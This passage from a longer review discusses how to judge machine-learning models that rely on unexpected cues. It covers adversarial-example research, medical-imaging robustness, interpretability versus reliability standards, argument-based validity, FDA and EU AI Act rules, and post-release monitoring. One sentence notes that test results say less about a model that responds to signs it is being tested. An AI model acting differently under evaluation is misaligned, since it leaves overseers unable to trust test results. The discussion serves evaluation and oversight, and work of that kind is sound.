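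He therefore thought it wasteful to discard every fragile feature, and dangerous to use such features without knowing where they come from. He called for researchers to classify them, study which networks and settings produce each type, and use triangulation, which means checking whether many different methods find the same feature in the same data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) began such a classification by separating fragile features entangled with visible ones from dataset artefacts that are independent of visible features.

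Buckner's argument gives a good reason to investigate a cue's origin, but calling the cue an artefact does not settle whether to use it. The processing differences that revealed the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays were artefacts, but they would have kept identifying the hospital until someone changed the equipment. Triangulation may not expose an artefact, because every method applied to the same pictures may find a pattern that a camera or a hospital left in them. Agreement between methods shows that the feature is not peculiar to one network, but researchers also have to vary the source of the pictures to rule out an artefact of data collection.

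In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of pictures that contained only fragile features and another that contained only sturdy ones, then trained networks on each in four ways. Three of these did not use labels, for example by having the network fill in missing parts of a picture. For each method, they divided the accuracy after training on each set by the accuracy after training on the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the sturdy features and 0.31 for the fragile ones. They concluded that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But the features came from networks trained with labels, which gave training with labels an advantage. A method may also fail to pick up a perfectly valid feature, just as people overlook a single coloured pixel.

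### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes them largely to the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which works well as long as few are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their overlaps add up to a large false signal. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. Gorton and Lewis could not control overlap in a realistic network, so they could not test whether it causes the weakness there.

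If they are right, an attack need not correspond to any single cue in the pictures that designers could accept or reject. The fault would lie in how the network encodes its cues, so checking whether each cue is valid would not find it.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, sort attacks by showing each altered picture to four more networks, which differ from the attacked one only in their random starting points. An attack that also changes these networks' answers has probably altered a predictive feature, while one that doesn't has exploited a blind spot of a single network. Very small alterations often exploited blind spots, while larger ones mostly used predictive features. Mild random changes, such as cropping and rotation, restored the right answer for about 86% of the pictures designed to fool only one network, compared with 4.5% of standard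 adversarial examples. Both sides in 2019 therefore described attacks that exist, and Crawford and colleagues think the two types lie on a continuum.

Fragile features can also mislead a network when there is no attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary network and one trained to resist attacks, using 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the resistant one was right on 2,140. Removing fine detail from those 2,140 let the ordinary network get 31.8% of them right. That figure is hard to interpret because the pictures were selected from those the ordinary network had got wrong, so its score could not fall. The larger count for the ordinary network suggests that fragile features help more often than they hurt on ordinary photographs.

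The balance can be different for pictures of lower quality. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on five sets of small medical images, both in the ordinary way and in a way that discourages fragile features. They then tested the networks on clean images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar faults. These are the average accuracies across categories for two of the sets:

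| Images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, fragile features discouraged | Corrupted, ordinary training | Corrupted, fragile features discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Ordinary training gives higher expected accuracy than training that discourages fragile features as long as fewer than about 37% of the tissue slides, or 24% of the retinal scans, are corrupted in this way. A clinic with well-maintained equipment should stay well below those limits. The limits might be different for real faults, since the corruptions were artificial, and training on corrupted images could have narrowed the gap between the two methods. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, discouraging fragile features did not help even when the images were corrupted.

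The limits also assume that nobody alters the images on purpose. Under deliberate attack, the networks with ordinary training classified at most 0.04% of images correctly, while those trained to avoid fragile features classified 57% to 74% correctly, depending on the dataset. A hospital would therefore need to ask who could change a scan before the model processes it, and whether any of those people would gain from a wrong diagnosis.

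## Proposed standards for accepting reliance on a cue

A hospital may know that a model relies on an odd cue, that the cue remained predictive at several other hospitals, and that nobody has a reason to tamper with it. The hospital must still decide whether that is enough to accept the model's reliance on the cue. One proposed standard requires that people be able to understand the model. Another requires only a good record of results, and a third requires evidence that connects the model to what it predicts.

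### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should use interpretable models when a decision could seriously affect someone's life. Designers restrict the form of these models so that people can follow them or so that the models obey known facts about the subject. For data in a table, such a model might be a short list of rules.

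Rudin objects to building a complex model first and explaining it afterwards. A perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of the explanations to ignore. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using different cues. In the reoffending data Rudin has worked with, race is correlated with age and criminal record, so an explanation based on race could closely match a model that uses only age and criminal record.

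Interpretable models may lose little accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin describes a model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. A longer form is also more likely to contain a mistake. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one.

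Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and suggests that this version would rarely allow one. Rudin's weaker proposal would only make sellers report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

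Neither proposal rules out unexpected cues. Rudin responds to people who value black boxes for finding hidden patterns by arguing that a flexible enough interpretable model might find the same patterns and show them. The breast cancer program described earlier supports this, since it was a regression on measured features and its developers could see that it used the stroma.

The pneumonia X-rays are a harder case. Rudin says that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed the network's use of the word "portable" on the images. But that network could recognize the hospital from most parts of an image, and explanations are poor at revealing cues that nobody suspects. A better argument for interpretability here is that a model limited to named lung features might never have learned to identify the hospital.

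### Reliable results without an explanation

Doctors often rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. A plausible explanation can also lead doctors to choose a harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was wrong.

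People who would accept a model's good record without an explanation conclude from such cases that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can harm patients. They also conclude that regulators should approve a model only for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view called computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors are justified in trusting a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

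- comparisons with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result is an artefact of the model
- the successes and failures of earlier uses
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma argue that a tool for explaining a black box only moves the problem, because users then need a reason to trust the tool. They accept that transparency can add to the evidence of reliability.

The main difficulty is deciding which conditions a record of reliability applies to. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. Google Flu Trends had a good record until the 2009 pandemic. A record is evidence about the conditions where it was collected, and when a policy relies on an unexpected cue, it is harder to know which of those conditions mattered.

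A reliable prediction still leaves open what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both could accept the prediction and be trying to keep the baby safe. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

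### Evidence that links a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. She compares three neural networks that are equally opaque but differ in how much such evidence they have.

One network identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Its link uncertainty is low because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, but the network is unreliable on darker skin, which was rare in its training pictures. Another network predicts many diseases from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of having the disease. This suggests that the network partly relies on doctors' decisions to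 order tests.

The third network guessed whether people on a dating website were gay or straight. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which was gay 91% of the time. For women, the figure was 83%. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and pose, which have nothing to do with those hormones, and Sullivan cites other evidence against the theory. The link uncertainty is therefore high even though the network is accurate.

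The evidence needed to accept reliance on a cue depends on what people want to claim. Sullivan writes about what scientists can learn from a model, whereas a hospital has to decide whether to use one. Grooming could be a stable cue for labelling more photographs from the same website, whatever the objections to doing so, without supporting the theory about hormones.

Transparency still matters on Sullivan's view. In later work, she says that the high-level features a model relies on matter more than its inner details, so an analyst would need to identify the cue but not trace every calculation. She adds in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a model needs both stronger outside evidence and more transparency when its mistakes would do more harm.

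### An unexpected cue that tests well

Suppose a health service records calls to its nurses from people with heart failure, and a neural network uses the recordings to predict who will need a hospital bed within 30 days. The designers expected it to rely on the symptoms callers describe, but an analyst finds that it relies heavily on the length of the pauses between phrases. The network is as accurate at three other call centres as at the first.

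Under Rudin's standard, the service should try to build an equally accurate model that takes pause length as an explicit input, and use it instead of the network. A reliabilist could accept the network for callers like those in the tests. Sullivan's idea, applied to this decision, would require evidence that the pauses come from breathlessness rather than from a slow phone line or speaking a second language.

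They disagree about what an explanation adds to a good record. If the service had tested the network at a large random sample of the centres that will use it, knowing why pauses work would hardly change the estimate of its accuracy there. But three centres are too few, and they may all have the same phone system. The hypothesis that pauses reflect breathlessness would then be useful because it makes testable predictions. For example, pauses should shorten after successful treatment and should predict admission on any phone line that preserves them. An explanation that suggests no further tests offers little more than the surgeons' theory about mastectomy did.

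### Breaking a claim into inferences

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a way to organize this evidence. They borrow argument-based validity from research on psychological and educational tests, where it means that a score is not valid or invalid in itself. What people can defend or attack is a particular conclusion drawn from the score:

measured performance + further assumptions → conclusion

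Their procedure has four steps:

1. State the intended conclusion and split it into smaller inferences.
2. List the conditions that would make each inference valid.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, which researchers have used to measure progress in computer vision. On a later replication of its test set, models scored about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore think that ImageNet scores can support claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often those models will be right on other images.

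The table applies the method to the invented pauses. The first row is an addition, because a claim about a cue also requires evidence that the network uses it. The other names come from Freiesleben and Zezulka:

| Inference | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the cue | The network relies on pause length | Its predictions change when an analyst edits the pauses | The editing also changed the background noise |
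| Generalization | It is accurate for new callers to the same centre | A large random sample of callers who were not in the training data | The same people appear in both sets |
| Extrapolation | It is accurate at other centres | Tests across different phone systems, languages and nurses | Some phone software removes silences |
| Conceptualization | The prediction reflects who is getting sicker | Pauses follow clinical measures of breathlessness | Admissions depend mostly on how many beds are free |
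| Decision | Nurses should call high-risk people back first | A trial of callbacks with and without the network, with results for each group | People who stammer take places from sicker callers |

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such inferences to the spans of a bridge, since the failure of one can bring down the conclusion. The service should therefore check the weakest one first. Here that is probably extrapolation, and the easiest check is to find out which centres have software that removes silences.

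Suppose the network then does well at seven of eight new centres and badly at the one with such software. The service can limit its claim to centres without the software, but it should test the narrower claim at centres it has not used yet, because it chose the exception after seeing the results.

Extrapolation can also succeed on one measure of accuracy and fail on another. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that combined models trained on several healthcare databases. The combined models ranked patients better in a database not used to train them, but their predicted risks were still badly wrong. The ranking is enough for a nurse deciding whom to call first, but a manager planning beds needs accurate risks. Test results are also weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if it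 responds to signs that it is being tested.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe another inference, from the best score achieved so far to the best score possible. In a 2017 contest, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These scores do not show that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because the data had 12,942 features for only 4,242 families and left out some things that mattered. One girl did better at school than predicted because she had a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. A company that had to prove that no interpretable model could match its black box would face the same difficulty, because failed attempts to build one are only weak evidence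 that nobody can.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The 67-page document covers a product from development through use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to describe a model's architecture, test it in representative populations, address bias early and watch for declining performance after release. Finalizing the guidance was on the FDA's second-priority list for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that it was still a draft but had moved to the top-priority list for 2027.

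Hogan Lovells' summary includes no requirement that developers identify the cues a trained model uses. A description of the architecture would not reveal them, since models with the same architecture can learn different cues from different data.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is already final, lets a developer plan changes to a device in advance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a plan describes the changes and how the developer will assess them. The firm also quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable duties. A retrained model can switch to another cue without losing accuracy, so a plan that measured only accuracy would not detect the switch. The developer of the heart-failure network could include the pause-editing test in its plan.

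In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also use data suited to its intended setting and monitor the system after sale. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

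The Act's closest requirement to identifying cues is that technical documentation must cover a system's general logic and the relevance of its different parameters. A provider could arguably satisfy this without finding out that a network relies on pauses. Rudin raises a related problem with Europe's earlier data protection law. She reads it as requiring only an explanation of an automated decision, and says it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate.

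### Monitoring after release

Some changes are visible before anyone knows the true outcomes. The health service could notice that pauses have become shorter at one centre, that more callers are using a second language or that the network is suddenly rating fewer people as high-risk. It could also notice that pause length no longer matches the breathlessness callers report, which would suggest that one of these cues has changed. In the retailer's churn data, Duan and colleagues found little overlap between the features of earlier and later customers, which the retailer could have checked within weeks.

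These signs can raise false alarms and miss real changes. A younger group of callers may pause less even though pauses still predict admission just as well. The relation between pauses and admission may also change while the pauses look the same as before, for instance because a new drug relieves breathlessness without preventing admissions, and detecting this requires data on who was admitted.

Outcomes can also mislead if the network affects them. Ploddi and colleagues point out that an effective model may lead to better treatment and so gradually appear less accurate. If nurses call high-risk people back and keep them out of hospital, the network's correct warnings will look like false alarms. The service should therefore compare callers who received the same care.

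Suppose a centre takes four calls a day, or about 120 a month, and tests the cue's validity every month. An earlier calculation showed that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 57 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in validity from 0.6 to 0.3. But 12 such tests a year would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Reducing the rate to 0.43% per test lowers the yearly figure to 5% but raises the number of outcomes needed to about 96. These numbers are rough because the calculation treats admission, a yes-or-no outcome, as a continuous measure.

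Each month has enough calls for the stricter test, but the service must wait 30 days after the last call to learn that call's outcome. If the cue weakens at the start of a month, the alarm comes two months later, after about 240 calls. More callers would not shorten the 30-day wait. For an outcome that takes a year, such as churn, a company with 1,000 new customers a day would make about 365,000 predictions before it saw the first outcome.

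### When to keep a fallback

A fallback is a second model that ignores the suspect cue. It is useful because it is ready immediately, while retraining the main model requires waiting for new outcomes.

In the earlier worked example, an operator who cares only about expected achievement should switch when the chance that the unexpected cue has collapsed is above about 61%.

An alarm may not be enough to reach that level. Suppose the cue has a 2% chance of collapsing in any month and the monthly test detects 80% of collapses. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, an alarm means only a 25% chance that the cue has collapsed, and the operator should wait for more evidence. If the rate is 0.43%, the chance is 79% and one alarm justifies switching. An operator who fears a reversal, or for whom errors have especially serious consequences, should switch sooner.

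Operators can sometimes switch to a fallback without any outcome data. The health service could use the fallback for every call that passes through software that removes silences, and keep the main network for the rest. The retailer could have started with a model that ignored discounts, because it had launched its promotion before it built the churn model.

A fallback is not worth keeping if it is worse than the nurses' own judgement, or if most of the harm would happen before anything triggered the switch. It also must not rely on close substitutes for the cue. Callers who pause more also speak fewer words per minute, so a fallback that used speaking rate would fail along with the main network. The service can check for this by editing the pauses and seeing whether the fallback's predictions change.
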